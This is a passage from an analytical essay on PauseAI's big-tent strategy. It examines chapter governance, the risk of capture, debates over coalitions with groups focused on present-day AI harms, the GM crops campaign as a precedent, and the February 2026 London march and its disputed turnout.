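Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and critic of the movement, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody encourages violence. If she is right, membership rules can't fully solve the problem, because people can read PauseAI's warnings without joining. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame such violence on the mere existence of campaign groups, and warned that ignoring people's concerns can itself feed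 resentment. Da Rui and Fournes call an association with violence potentially "catastrophic" for PauseAI and promise to dissociate the group publicly from anyone who advocates it.

PauseAI also stays out of party politics, but people with party loyalties can join. On its values page, it argues that people tend to group their opinions into left and right, and that AI safety does not yet belong to either group. Members therefore have to set aside their other political views when they campaign. A climate activist can join out of concern about how much electricity data centres use, but should not expect PauseAI to take a position on coal or nuclear power.

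There is some evidence that politicians accept this neutrality. PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament in February 2026 had panellists from four political families, according to da Rui and Fournes. Eight of the parliament's more than 700 members attended, so the conference showed that interest in the subject could cross party lines, but not that it was widespread.

### Who controls the message

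The more people join for different reasons, the more likely they are to change what the group is for. Da Rui and Fournes call this danger "capture" or "drift". They watch for chapters whose messages depart from PauseAI's core values, and for entryism, in which outsiders join an organisation to take it over.

PauseAI's main defence is its federation of local groups and national chapters. Under its charter of March 2026, people can form an informal local group, but the group needs approval from the national chapter or the organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. A group can become a chapter once it has shown it can run sustained campaigns and keep a core team together. Chapters get more support and carry more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

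PauseAI used to expect national groups to follow the global strategy and adapt it to local conditions. Chapters must now adopt a shared set of values, a mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and the code of conduct. They can add to these documents but not contradict them.

Some people can join PauseAI but can't speak for it, because they don't hold its required positions. Every chapter has to affirm PauseAI's core positions, including that AI will soon matter more than the internet and is "not just a speculative bubble". An AI ethics activist who thinks companies exaggerate what their products can do could want a pause and march for it, but could not honestly defend that position to a journalist.

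PauseAI asks more of its spokespeople. Its *Core messaging and talking points* lists what every representative must at least be able to explain, including that superintelligence may be less than a decade away and that nobody knows how to make it safe. The guide uses present-day harms mainly as a starting point. It recommends opening with what people can already see, such as AI replacing customer service jobs, and then moving on to the more powerful systems that companies are building. PauseAI's 2026 campaign about employment follows the same pattern, and da Rui and Fournes describe job losses as an "accessible entry point" to a conversation about catastrophe.

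The central organisation can enforce this by revoking a chapter's licence to use the name. As of mid-2026, it was still taking ownership of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, so that it could withdraw those too. Local groups pass regional media requests to their national chapter, and chapters pass important ones to the international communications director.

PauseAI is open to people with many different worries, but it does not give them equal power over what it asks for. New recruits cannot simply vote to change its focus. PauseAI says its executive team sets strategy and allocates resources, while senior volunteers and chapter leaders can advise the team through a council.

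Da Rui and Fournes's claim that drift is "reversible by design" is only partly convincing. If PauseAI revoked a chapter's licence, the chapter would lose its name and perhaps its accounts, but its members would still know one another and it would keep its contacts in parliament. The international organisation has little extra financial leverage over the French chapter, which funds itself, and PauseAI Australia could keep working if the international organisation stopped.

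The licence also gives PauseAI no power over a group that does not depend on it. After PauseAI disendorsed PauseAI US, a participant in the LessWrong thread *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* suggested that a funder might make a deal with Elmore to hand over the name. The suggestion would make little sense if PauseAI could have taken the name back on its own.

Central control creates its own risk, because anyone who captured the leadership could use the same powers to control the chapters. A reader of da Rui and Fournes's appeal passed on a related worry, that companies or governments might redirect a mass movement towards policies that entrenched the leading AI firms. Someone replying on PauseAI's behalf accepted that the threat was real, but argued that a clear demand would make tampering easier to notice and that dividing power between the centre and the chapters would avoid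 a single point of failure. They also proposed teaching members to expect companies to pretend to meet PauseAI's demands.

A director of PauseAI Australia described telling a meeting of national chapters about a volunteer's proposal for ethical investment guidelines that would take account of a company's contribution to catastrophic risk. Within minutes, a representative with experience of climate campaigning warned that companies could set up a sham consortium, and gave examples of greenwashing. This is a single anecdote from someone inside the organisation, but it suggests that people from other causes can help protect PauseAI's mission as well as threaten it.

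### When extinction is not the main worry

PauseAI Australia has had to deal with this mixture of motives. David Gould, a maths teacher who became one of its founding directors, estimates that about half of those who join are "much less interested in the extinction risk" than in other complaints about AI. He sees a real risk that PauseAI could become merely "an anti-AI vehicle".

Gould's figure is an impression, not a survey result, and he calls the Australian group "very, very small", so it does not show what proportion of members elsewhere think the same way. It is still useful because he is an organiser who meets new recruits and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. He was commenting on a fundraising appeal to donors who care mostly about extinction, and his estimate was unlikely to reassure them.

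Gould's chapter does not turn these people away, but it keeps its message to politicians and journalists centred on extinction. If somebody brings up data centre construction, for example, volunteers try to stick to the facts and then return to existential risk.

The chapter's public work broadly fits that description. In September 2025 it petitioned the Australian House of Representatives for independent safety evaluations of all future frontier AI systems and for Australia to promote a treaty to pause their development. The petition collected 168 signatures in 30 days, according to PauseAI's log of the chapter's activities. Volunteers also attended an online workshop about AI and young people's mental health, so they have taken an interest in other problems despite the focus on extinction.

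A member who joined because of data centres adds support to a message about extinction and may get little help with data centres in return. This arrangement is fair if the chapter explains it at the start, since the member does want a pause. It is harder to defend if PauseAI recruits people over one worry and tells them only later that it will speak mostly about another.

Some members may change their minds. In earlier comments on LessWrong, Gould described his views on extinction as "sceptical/uncertain". He didn't see how a layperson should choose between experts who disagreed so sharply, and he thought he might be among those who believed AI's real problems lay elsewhere. Further reading and private conversations persuaded him to volunteer. His case shows that a person's reasons for worrying about AI can change. But he already took the danger seriously when he joined PauseAI, so it doesn't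 show that joining changes those reasons.

Some other chapters have chosen differently. An AI safety researcher who read Gould's account welcomed the focus on extinction, said that PauseAI in Britain seemed quite different, and asked whether the Australians could advise it. One of Gould's colleagues replied that they had asked a volunteer to raise the matter at the federation's international meetings. The central organisation can discipline a chapter that contradicts the core positions, but a chapter can talk mostly about jobs or data centres without contradicting any of them.

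## Should people with different worries about AI campaign together?

PauseAI's open membership makes sense only if a broad campaign is a good way to win a pause, and people who fear extinction from AI disagree about whether it is. Before PauseAI UK's joint march in February 2026, its organiser wrote that most people in AI safety liked big-tent protests in theory but had misgivings about working with groups that did not emphasise existential risk. Supporters of a coalition think people with different fears can back the same policy and together supply enough votes to pass it. Critics expect that the allies will want other policies, or that more skilful political operators will take over the movement.

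### What allies could add

A ban on training more powerful AI could appeal to people with different fears, because it would delay systems that might escape human control as well as systems that might take over more office work or make more convincing deepfakes. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the biggest shared concern may be the concentration of wealth and power in a tiny elite. A trade unionist may resent that elite for taking the profits, and someone who fears extinction may resent it for risking everyone's lives, but both could support public control over what it builds.

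The essay's example is the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, which a friend of the writer founded in 2026 to campaign for AI safety and a treaty between two countries. Its members include an effective altruism chapter at Carnegie Mellon University, the Pitt Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each. The coalition is too young to have achieved much, but it shows that some unions will publicly endorse such a campaign, and that a coalition can easily become associated with one political party.

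More members should also mean more political weight. Da Rui and Fournes follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Allies add numbers but can reduce unity, so a coalition is not necessarily stronger by this measure. Da Rui and Fournes also think politicians hate to be wrong alone. They compare a politician to someone choosing a restaurant for a date, who picks a crowded but unremarkable place over an empty one with a good reputation because the crowd will share the blame if the food is bad.

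Persuading officials in private has had mixed results. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a fairly mild bill that would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and undergo audits. AI companies opposed it and the governor vetoed it. But a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, and it did so by talking about extinction.

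Governments can also act without public pressure. One reader of da Rui and Fournes's appeal pointed to the American administration's ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, for which there had been no visible public demand. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act on their own, but replied that another executive can undo such a decision just as quickly. A treaty would have to survive changes of government, so his reply is a good argument for public support, though it doesn't show that the support must come from a coalition.

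The evidence that other worries mobilise more people is stronger. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act on an index. Environmental harm scored highest, at 100, job losses scored 58, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. These results appear in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur who is new to AI safety.

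*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) had already recommended that campaigners start from everyday harms. CFG, a European think tank that co-wrote the paper, says in its summary that extinction messages fail to hold people's attention because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and find nothing about their own lives in the story. Da Rui and Fournes likewise expect people to organise better when protecting their own interests than when acting for future generations.

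The entrepreneur compares PauseAI's largest march, with about 300 people, to a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition is much easier than marching through London, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Still, local opposition in the United States stalled more than $156 billion of planned data-centre construction in 2025, far more than any campaign about extinction has. However, someone who opposes a data centre because of its water use does not necessarily support a treaty on frontier AI.

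Supporters of a coalition hope that people who join over one worry about AI will come to share others. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, said that extinction was his main concern but that campaigners had to take "side roads" to reach it. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, traced concerns about jobs, surveillance and data centres to one cause, investors and executives with too much power and no accountability. A worker whose employer replaces her with software loses some say over her own life, as everyone would if humanity lost control of the future to AI.

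A narrow grievance has grown into broad regulation before. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had promoted. The debate widened from harmful posts to the design of the platforms, and Britain's Online Safety Act eventually covered content moderation, age checks and continuing oversight by a regulator. But those measures all concerned online platforms, whereas a data centre's water use is much further removed from a treaty on superintelligence.

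Campaigners on each side have also worried that the other side's message will crowd out their own. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this in experiments with 10,800 British and American participants, and found that stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present-day harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, treats this as evidence against the idea that individuals have a limited amount of concern, but notes that funding and regulators' attention might still shift. The finding mainly reassures AI ethics activists, since people who want a pause worry more that talk of jobs and water use will draw attention away from extinction.

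### The campaign against genetically modified crops

In 2023, a researcher on a summer project about existential risk studied Europe's protests against genetically modified (GM) crops for lessons about AI. The researcher, who had joined several AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops, surveyed six expert historians, and spent another 10 hours on social movements in general. The researcher was less confident about the lessons for AI than about the history.

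GM crops made a useful comparison because powerful companies were promoting a profitable new technology that had not yet caused an obvious disaster. In the mid-1980s most Europeans did not know what GM technology was, but between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients, national governments imposed bans, and Europe effectively stopped approving new GM crops from 1999 to 2002. Environmental, consumer and religious groups worked alongside farmers. The researcher found no protests of tens of thousands of people and concluded that small protests can work.

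The researcher attributed much of the change to trigger events, shocking or symbolic incidents that suddenly draw attention to an issue. Mad cow disease made headlines in March 1996, the month GM crops arrived in Europe, and scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997. Neither had any logical connection with GM food, but press coverage grew rapidly and became more hostile. The researcher thought a strike by AI safety researchers or mass redundancies could have a similar effect. This is a good reason to have allies in advance, because if redundancies cause the outcry, a movement with union allies will be much better placed than one that has only talked about extinction.

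The researcher also recommended talking less about probabilities and more about injustice. Opponents of GM crops had a clear culprit, the seed company Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan". AI protesters used slogans such as "10% chance of extinction is too high" and tended to blame capitalism or an arms race. The researcher thought they should instead attack executives who acknowledge that AI might kill everyone but keep building it. This message could also help hold a coalition together, since artists and people who fear extinction are angry at many of the same companies.

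The researcher was optimistic about alliances with artists, citing the theory of "Baptists and bootleggers". During Prohibition in the United States, people who thought alcohol immoral and smugglers who profited from the ban both supported it. Artists similarly have a financial interest in restricting companies that train on their work. If their lawsuits succeeded, developers might have to remove artistic material from their training data, which would make frontier models harder to train.

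AI ethics groups seemed less promising as allies. Halting frontier AI would not stop facial recognition or autonomous weapons, the main concerns of Privacy International and the Campaign Against Killer Robots. Groups opposed to biased algorithms had more to gain from a pause, but they were not calling for it. The Algorithmic Justice League, one of these groups, had dismissed fears of extinction as "corporate-funded junk science". The researcher saw no use in a broad coalition whose members squabbled.

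The GM case gives little support to the advice about artists, which comes from Prohibition and cases such as car-emissions rules. According to the same study, the GM campaign did not depend on an alliance between environmentalists and businesses seeking protection from competition, and the farmers who joined had other important motives. The pessimism about AI ethics activists may be out of date. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a later forum post, reports signs that these activists increasingly share safety concerns and that safety advocates are paying more attention to social problems. PauseAI UK found a partner for its London march among critics of present-day AI.

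The GM campaign also had an easier task than PauseAI, because European governments could restrict GM crops without persuading the United States or China to do the same. The campaign evidently shows that a broad movement can stop a technology even when it doesn't need stopping. Many plant scientists think the restrictions were a mistake, and when a reader raised this, the researcher agreed that Europe had over-regulated GM crops.

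### A coalition might win the wrong rules

Some critics accept that a coalition could win new laws but expect those laws to do nothing to prevent extinction. One argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI policy has many dimensions, so a movement of environmentalists, artists and safety advocates might end up with rules on image generators, which almost nobody considers an existential risk. Strict copyright rules could even make matters worse by concentrating control of AI, because large companies can license pictures or already own them, while independent research groups such as EleutherAI rely on openly available data.

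A supporter of PauseAI replied that a pause would help every cause opposed to AI. The critic answered that limiting only the largest models would do almost nothing about other worries, and that restrictions on smaller systems would barely reduce the risk of extinction. This seems right about image generators, which would still be available during a pause, so illustrators would keep losing commissions to them. It is less convincing about jobs, because frontier models can now do long stretches of a programmer's work, which gives programmers their own reason to want a halt to more capable models.

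Leicht makes a related argument about bargaining. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. Leicht thinks such a bill could pass only with support from people worried about jobs, inequality and the environment, nearly all of whom have bigger lobbies than people worried about catastrophe. When negotiators had to drop something, they would probably drop details that only safety advocates cared about, such as restrictions on what companies develop for internal use.

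A mixed coalition helped defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, when 99 senators voted to remove it. But Leicht points out that uniting people against a law is much easier than uniting them behind a new one. People can oppose the same bill for incompatible reasons, whereas a bill to pause AI has to specify what stops, where and for how long.

PauseAI would leave the drafting of policy to experts. Fournes adds that having many voters worried about catastrophe would also help with other good policies, such as international red lines or the technical capacity to pause. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, doubts that experts could direct public pressure so precisely. The vaguer a movement's demands, the more easily a politician can satisfy them with a law that sounds tough but does little. PauseAI is less exposed to this than a general "AI safety" movement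 because it has a definite demand, but its allies may not insist on that demand.

Leicht prefers separate groups that each represent one constituency and campaign on its issues. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress on legislation against AI-generated images of child abuse. Such groups could still support one another in particular fights without maintaining a common organisation. Two groups that march together but keep their own members and demands are closer to this arrangement than to a big tent.

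### Allies might mean different things

A coalition can also agree on a word without agreeing on what it means. One reader of the London march announcement called this a "conflationary alliance" and feared it would backfire. "Pause" is an obvious candidate, since even PauseAI's members can disagree about when a pause should end. A resident may mean only that nobody should build another data centre until the electricity grid can cope. That resident could campaign beside safety advocates for months before a partial concession revealed that they wanted different things.

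In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab said the climate movement holds together because its members agree on one goal, to slow and reverse warming. She wondered whether AI groups could ever agree on a comparable goal, but thought they might if they met regularly. AI campaigners also lack a measure of progress as convenient as temperature. Leicht notes that road-safety campaigners can count deaths and change their demands accordingly, but there is no comparable statistic for whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

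The allies may not even agree on the facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the situation would overwhelm an alliance, and gave the water use of data centres as an example. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that safety advocates do more harm than good when they answer every complaint about data centres with a correction, because people feel they are being called stupid. It recommends acknowledging the broader complaint that the companies ignore their neighbours. That may keep a meeting friendly, but the allies would still have to agree on what a joint leaflet says about water.

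Another reader of the march announcement objected that present-day harms distract from what the public most needs to understand. In this reader's view, the policies that would help are radical, such as a treaty with China or a rule that no private individual may own more than eight of the chips used for AI. Politicians could pass them only if people understood, at least roughly, that companies intend to build AI more capable than any human, that nobody knows how to control it, and that competition stops any one company from slowing down. The reader said that even people who work at AI companies tend to slip back into imagining a better chatbot.

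Some present-day harms, unlike noise from a data centre, can help people understand how hard AI is to control. For example, a parent learns something about this on finding out that companies cannot reliably make a chatbot safe for teenagers. Rogers also thinks that technical experts underestimate how well the public can follow complicated subjects. The objection is therefore more a reason to choose allies and examples carefully than a reason to avoid campaigning on present-day harms altogether.

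Voters can help pass a treaty without understanding it in detail if they trust the people who drafted it. But keeping the treaty for ten or twenty years is harder for a campaign that relies on numbers. Once the treaty delays a useful product or restricts sales of computer hardware, people who joined over electricity bills may see no reason to go on supporting it.

### Somebody else might take over

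One commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* passed on a warning from a group chat that companies or governments might redirect a mass movement. Inexperienced campaigners may gather a large "blob" of political will, which more skilful operators then seize and use for something else. The example given was the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator that was meant to protect the public from the railroads but arguably ended up helping them suppress competition.

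The commenter described how this could happen with AI. Leading companies might set up a sham self-regulatory body and win it a place on the panel that decides which research is allowed. The panel would then block their competitors. Even a treaty might exempt "safety research", which would let the same companies keep working towards superintelligence. The campaigners would have provided the political pressure for a ban that applied to everyone except the companies they feared most.

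Other readers replied that this was an argument against any regulation, since companies can also capture a regulator created without a public campaign. One doubted that the outcome would be worse than no regulation, because at least fewer companies would be racing. The commenter, who supported campaigning for a halt, agreed that the warning was a weak reason to give up, but thought private negotiations had some natural protection that a public movement lacks.

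PauseAI replied that it was not building a blob, and gave Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against inequality, as an example of people who shared a grievance but had no clear demand. Fournes likewise relied on PauseAI's precise demand to protect it from capture.

This protects well against crude substitutes, such as a voluntary code in place of a treaty. But PauseAI is much less precise about what would count as safe enough to end the pause, and a sham industry body would exploit that vagueness by writing weak standards that met the condition in PauseAI's charter.

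Precise demands also go out of date. Leicht's examples of demands that would have become unworkable are a halt at GPT-4's level and a threshold of 10^25 operations, both of which PauseAI has proposed. Asking for a halt to "more powerful" AI avoids this problem but gives others more room to interpret the demand.

Popular causes could take over a movement as easily as companies could. Leicht expects the 2028 American presidential election to be fairly populist, and thinks hostility to big business would hold a movement's attention better than technical arguments about losing control of AI. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become polarised along party lines in the United States and that AI campaigners had to avoid this "at all costs". A coalition with mostly left-wing allies would find that difficult, even if its own statements were neutral.

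PauseAI's supporters also argue that a public movement will emerge whatever they do. A reader from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, thought that if PauseAI did not lead it, a group concerned with labour, copyright or some other risk would. McCoy similarly expects Congress to legislate on AI in any case, influenced by whichever groups have organised. More than 800 local groups in 49 American states already oppose data centres, and they formed without PauseAI.

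Leicht responds that organisers can damage support that would have existed without them. Politicians treat spontaneous anger as a sign of what many other voters think, and will discount it if they suspect wealthy donors paid for it. That is a reason for PauseAI to be open about its funding, but hardly a reason to leave campaigning to others. If a movement is coming anyway, PauseAI has to decide how closely to associate itself with the rest of it.

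### Four demands compared

Suppose a coalition makes four demands, including one for binding citizens' assemblies. In these assemblies, citizens, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and make decisions that the government must carry out. Pull the Plug, a real group founded in Britain in late 2025 to campaign mainly on present-day harms, asks for them.

| Demand | Who would want it most | Would it slow frontier AI? |
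|---|---|---|
| Treaty on frontier training | People who fear extinction, and workers who expect better AI to replace them | Yes, if the United States and China both join and comply |
| Consent for training on art | Artists, writers and actors | Probably a little, until developers buy licences or find other data |
| Data-centre moratorium | Nearby residents and environmental campaigners | Yes in the country that passes it, but developers could build elsewhere |
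| Binding citizens' assemblies | AI ethics activists and campaigners for democracy | Only if the citizens decide to slow it |

All of these demands overlap with PauseAI's own. It has proposed a ban on training with copyrighted material, and it wants democratic control before frontier training resumes. But a single government could grant every demand except the treaty. The coalition would therefore probably win the treaty last, if at all, and might lose members each time an earlier demand was met, perhaps starting with the artists.

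The data-centre moratorium would slow frontier AI more than the consent rule would, especially if the United States adopted it. But existing data centres would keep running, and PauseAI says it does not want a unilateral pause. If chips and investment moved abroad, a later treaty might have to cover countries with less interest in signing it.

Citizens' assemblies are the hardest demand to judge. One reader of the London announcement thought they would be a disaster, given what much of the public believes about vaccines and GM crops. Another replied that assemblies usually produce reasonable policies because they pay members for their time and give them expert evidence. But an assembly might hear the evidence and decide that frontier AI should continue, in which case PauseAI would have helped create a binding decision against its own demand.

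The coalition could ask every group to support all four demands. This would give each group a reason to join, but PauseAI would have to campaign about electricity and art. Or the coalition could ask them to support only the treaty and leave the other demands to the groups that care about them, much as PauseAI requires its members to agree only on wanting a pause. Fewer groups would join, but those that did would be more likely to stay if a government offered them something else.

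## What happened when PauseAI marched with critics of present-day AI in London?

On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI UK organised the march with several smaller groups and Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns mainly on AI's present-day harms. The march tested PauseAI's big-tent approach more than recruiting individuals does, because new members accept PauseAI's demand when they join, whereas the other groups brought their own demands, speakers and placards.

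The march was several times larger than PauseAI UK's earlier protests. But some people who feared extinction thought other complaints drowned out theirs. Two participants' accounts also contradict a claim PauseAI later made about the closing discussion.

### The organisers and their demands

According to Transformer, Pull the Plug's founders were Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug promises to set up its own citizens' assembly if the British government refuses to fund a binding one. On its home page, the group complained about lost jobs, copied art, discrimination, and teenagers who turn to chatbots for mental health support. It also mentioned experts who fear that AI could go rogue once essential infrastructure depends on it.

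Unlike some AI ethics activists, Pull the Plug did not dismiss existential risk. Lurken told Transformer that campaigners could talk about both what AI is already doing to people and "less likely but very serious scenarios", without setting one against the other. PauseAI's spokespeople would probably not call the danger unlikely, but they could work with anyone who took it seriously.

A third organiser, Assemble, promotes citizens' assemblies as a way to represent the public better. Other supporters of the march included Mad Youth Organise, which wants a tax on big technology companies to fund mental health programmes, and Black Sox, which works for global equity for Africa and the Global South.

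PauseAI asked for less than a treaty that day. On its sign-up page, it demanded that the chief executive of every AI company publicly support a "pause in principle", which meant promising to pause if every other company and country did so at the same time and independent auditors checked that they had. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already told a reporter, Emily Chang, that he would support this, although one marcher remembered him saying only "I think so". PauseAI wrote that it had "two to go", meaning Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

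A chief executive would give up very little by making the promise, since no company would have to stop until all of them did. That makes it a realistic demand for a street protest, but it also limits what PauseAI would gain. The promise would mainly be useful politically, because a minister could no longer say that the leading companies would never accept a treaty.

It is not clear that the whole coalition called on the chief executives to back a pause. PauseAI (2026) wrote in its press release that the marchers had done so, and one attendee later wrote that the organising groups had agreed on the pause beforehand. But PauseAI's sign-up page put the demand under the heading "PauseAI's Demand". The other sign-up page, Pull the Plug's *March Against The Machines*, asked only for citizens' assemblies and did not mention a pause.

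Two days after the march, the regulatory news service MLex summarised an official statement in which the campaigners asked for both. Its summary, *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), describes the pause in almost the same words that PauseAI had used to describe its British chapter. The statement may therefore have listed what each group wanted without committing every group to the whole list. Pull the Plug probably accepted the pause as a theme for the day and went on campaigning for something else. People who signed up through its page could have arrived without knowing that the march included a message for chief executives.

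Before the march, PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum (*Joseph Miller's quick takes*) that he had found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with. But he had kept the two brands distinct so that PauseAI's message would stay on the risks of future AI. PauseAI UK had its own sign-up page and its own demands about slowing frontier development. Marchers could also take a placard in PauseAI's orange and black instead of one of Pull the Plug's.

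These arrangements protected PauseAI's written demands, but they did not cover the speeches or the name of the event. Both groups called it the March Against the Machines, though PauseAI's page also used the title "AI Safety March". The first name suits neither group, since PauseAI says it is not against technology and Pull the Plug writes that "we are not against tech, nor are we anti-AI". Pull the Plug still used the name again for a march with Extinction Rebellion on 5 December 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

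Lurken's background could have been a problem, because Extinction Rebellion is known for blocking roads and inviting arrest, and PauseAI turns away people who want to break the law. PauseAI told people signing up that the march would be nonviolent, legal and "liaised with the police", to make it suitable for families. Nobody who wrote about the march reported any arrests.

### Who marched and who spoke

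The crowd was as mixed as PauseAI had hoped. Transformer's reporter met three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". She said AI was copying her community's work and replacing the people who made it. Her friend feared a time when nobody would need to make such work, and the group worried about what the "crushing of creativity" would do to humanity.

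Other protesters thought people mostly used AI for frivolous things, such as making memes, and doubted that it would ever be worth the harm. A musician called Andy suggested a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses. His idea is stricter than PauseAI's policy in one respect, because people would also have to justify their uses of existing AI. He and PauseAI could still march together for a halt to frontier AI.

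Many people mentioned data centres and their water use. Global Action Plan, a group that coordinated demonstrations against data centres around Britain that weekend, supported the march.

The march also drew the kind of people who had usually come to PauseAI's protests, from universities, technology and policy. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but was alarmed by how fast they were improving. His main worry was the scenario in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. "I'm not a luddite," he told Transformer, "but I wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity."

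That same week, Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and OpenAI replaced it as a supplier of AI for classified systems. Transformer's reporter expected everyone to be talking about this, but the protesters she asked had not been following it. The march evidently reached people who do not read AI news every day, whom PauseAI needs to become a mass movement.

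The speakers were at least as varied as the crowd. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, spoke about autonomous weapons and compared the present to the start of the nuclear age, when countries also had to choose between cooperation and competition. Autonomous weapons were a sensible subject for this audience because, according to Social Change Lab research seen by Transformer, they are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

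The independent outlet Real Media reported the guest speeches in more detail. Rachael Kent of King's College London, who had won a £1.5 billion case against Apple on behalf of 36 million App Store customers, argued that recommendation algorithms spread health misinformation because it attracts attention. She wanted regulators to audit the algorithms and punish companies for harm. Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, said developers had asked to connect 140 new data centres that would need 50 gigawatts in total, more than the 45 gigawatts Britain had used at its peak on the coldest day of that February.

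Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, spoke outside Google DeepMind. He described leaving the AI industry as the only decent thing to do and encouraged people inside the companies to become whistleblowers. He told the crowd that the groups in the coalition did not agree on everything, but that people concerned with safety, labour, art and democracy had all reached the same conclusion, which was to "slow down".

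That phrase was probably the most that the whole crowd could agree on. Stoneham's figures support building fewer data centres, which would slow frontier AI as a side effect. Kent's proposals would hardly affect frontier AI, because companies could train new models while regulators audited the old algorithms.

An Extinction Rebellion volunteer used "pause" in another sense. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), she wrote that the marchers were "asking for a pause", long enough for people to decide together what they were building. She did not think the technology was inherently evil, and she described people in the crowd who imagined AI tools that would expand human creativity. Her pause could end after a good public debate, while PauseAI's also required somebody to solve alignment first.

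### How many came, and with whom

Estimates of the turnout vary, partly because people were counting different things. Transformer reported a peak of 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. PauseAI's press release said "more than 300", and Real Media reported a couple of hundred. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026), a hostile column in *The Spectator*, reported 100 people at the opening rally, though others may have joined later. One marcher guessed 300 and was 80% confident that the number was between 200 and 500. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of "thousands", far more than any other estimate.

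Pull the Plug's figure is possible but seems high. Two participants' descriptions of the assembly suggest that roughly 100 people attended, at about a dozen tables of up to eight. Even if none of them had marched, adding them to the 300 would make only about 400. The rest would have to be people who joined the march late or left early.

All of these figures except Evans's are far higher than the turnout at PauseAI UK's earlier protests. Miller recalled in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that only he and the man who organised it attended the chapter's first protest, in 2023. Its protest in June 2025 drew a few dozen people. Miller told Transformer that the London march would look tiny compared with what came next, and PauseAI UK's own march that November drew around 1,000 people, according to Mills.

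It is harder to establish how much of the growth in February came from allies. An attendee guessed afterwards that Pull the Plug's supporters had outnumbered PauseAI's by about three to one. With 300 marchers, that would mean 225 from Pull the Plug and 75 from PauseAI. PauseAI's share would be 50 if the crowd was 200, or 125 if it was 500.

The guess was based on sign-ups through Luma, the events website PauseAI used, and on what the attendee saw on the day. A copy of PauseAI's page from before the march shows 92 people planning to come. If four in five of them came, that would be about 74 people, which fits the guess. But more people could have registered later, some would have come without registering, and registration did not show what anyone believed. The page's title named both groups, so an illustrator who had never heard of either could have signed up there.

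PauseAI UK later wrote that the two groups were represented in equal numbers, which would give it about 150 marchers. It did not explain how it knew, and it had an interest in looking like an equal partner. The placards weakly support its claim. One marcher thought that about half of them carried PauseAI's messages and a third Pull the Plug's, but the organisers were handing them out, so the proportions partly reflect how many each group had printed. At the same marcher's table in the assembly, three people out of six worried mainly about extinction, but that is far too small a sample to settle the question.

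Whether PauseAI brought 75 or 150 of the marchers matters for judging the coalition. PauseAI UK estimates that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. If 50 people came in June 2025, that trend would have produced about 110 by the end of February without an alliance. A turnout of 75 would mean that PauseAI grew more slowly than usual and relied on Pull the Plug for the impressive total. If it brought 150, it beat its own trend, and the alliance might have attracted people to PauseAI. Nobody has published evidence good enough to choose between these possibilities.

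### The assembly in the church hall

The march ended at a church in Bloomsbury, where the organisers served free hot food and Assemble ran a discussion. People sat in small groups and talked about what worried them and what they thought should happen. One person from each table then summarised the conversation for the room, and at the end somebody gave an overall summary.

In a mid-2026 appeal for money, da Rui and Fournes listed the march among PauseAI's achievements. They wrote that people who had come because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly. This would be very good for PauseAI's big-tent approach, since it would mean that critics of present-day AI tended to adopt the group's demand after spending an afternoon with it.

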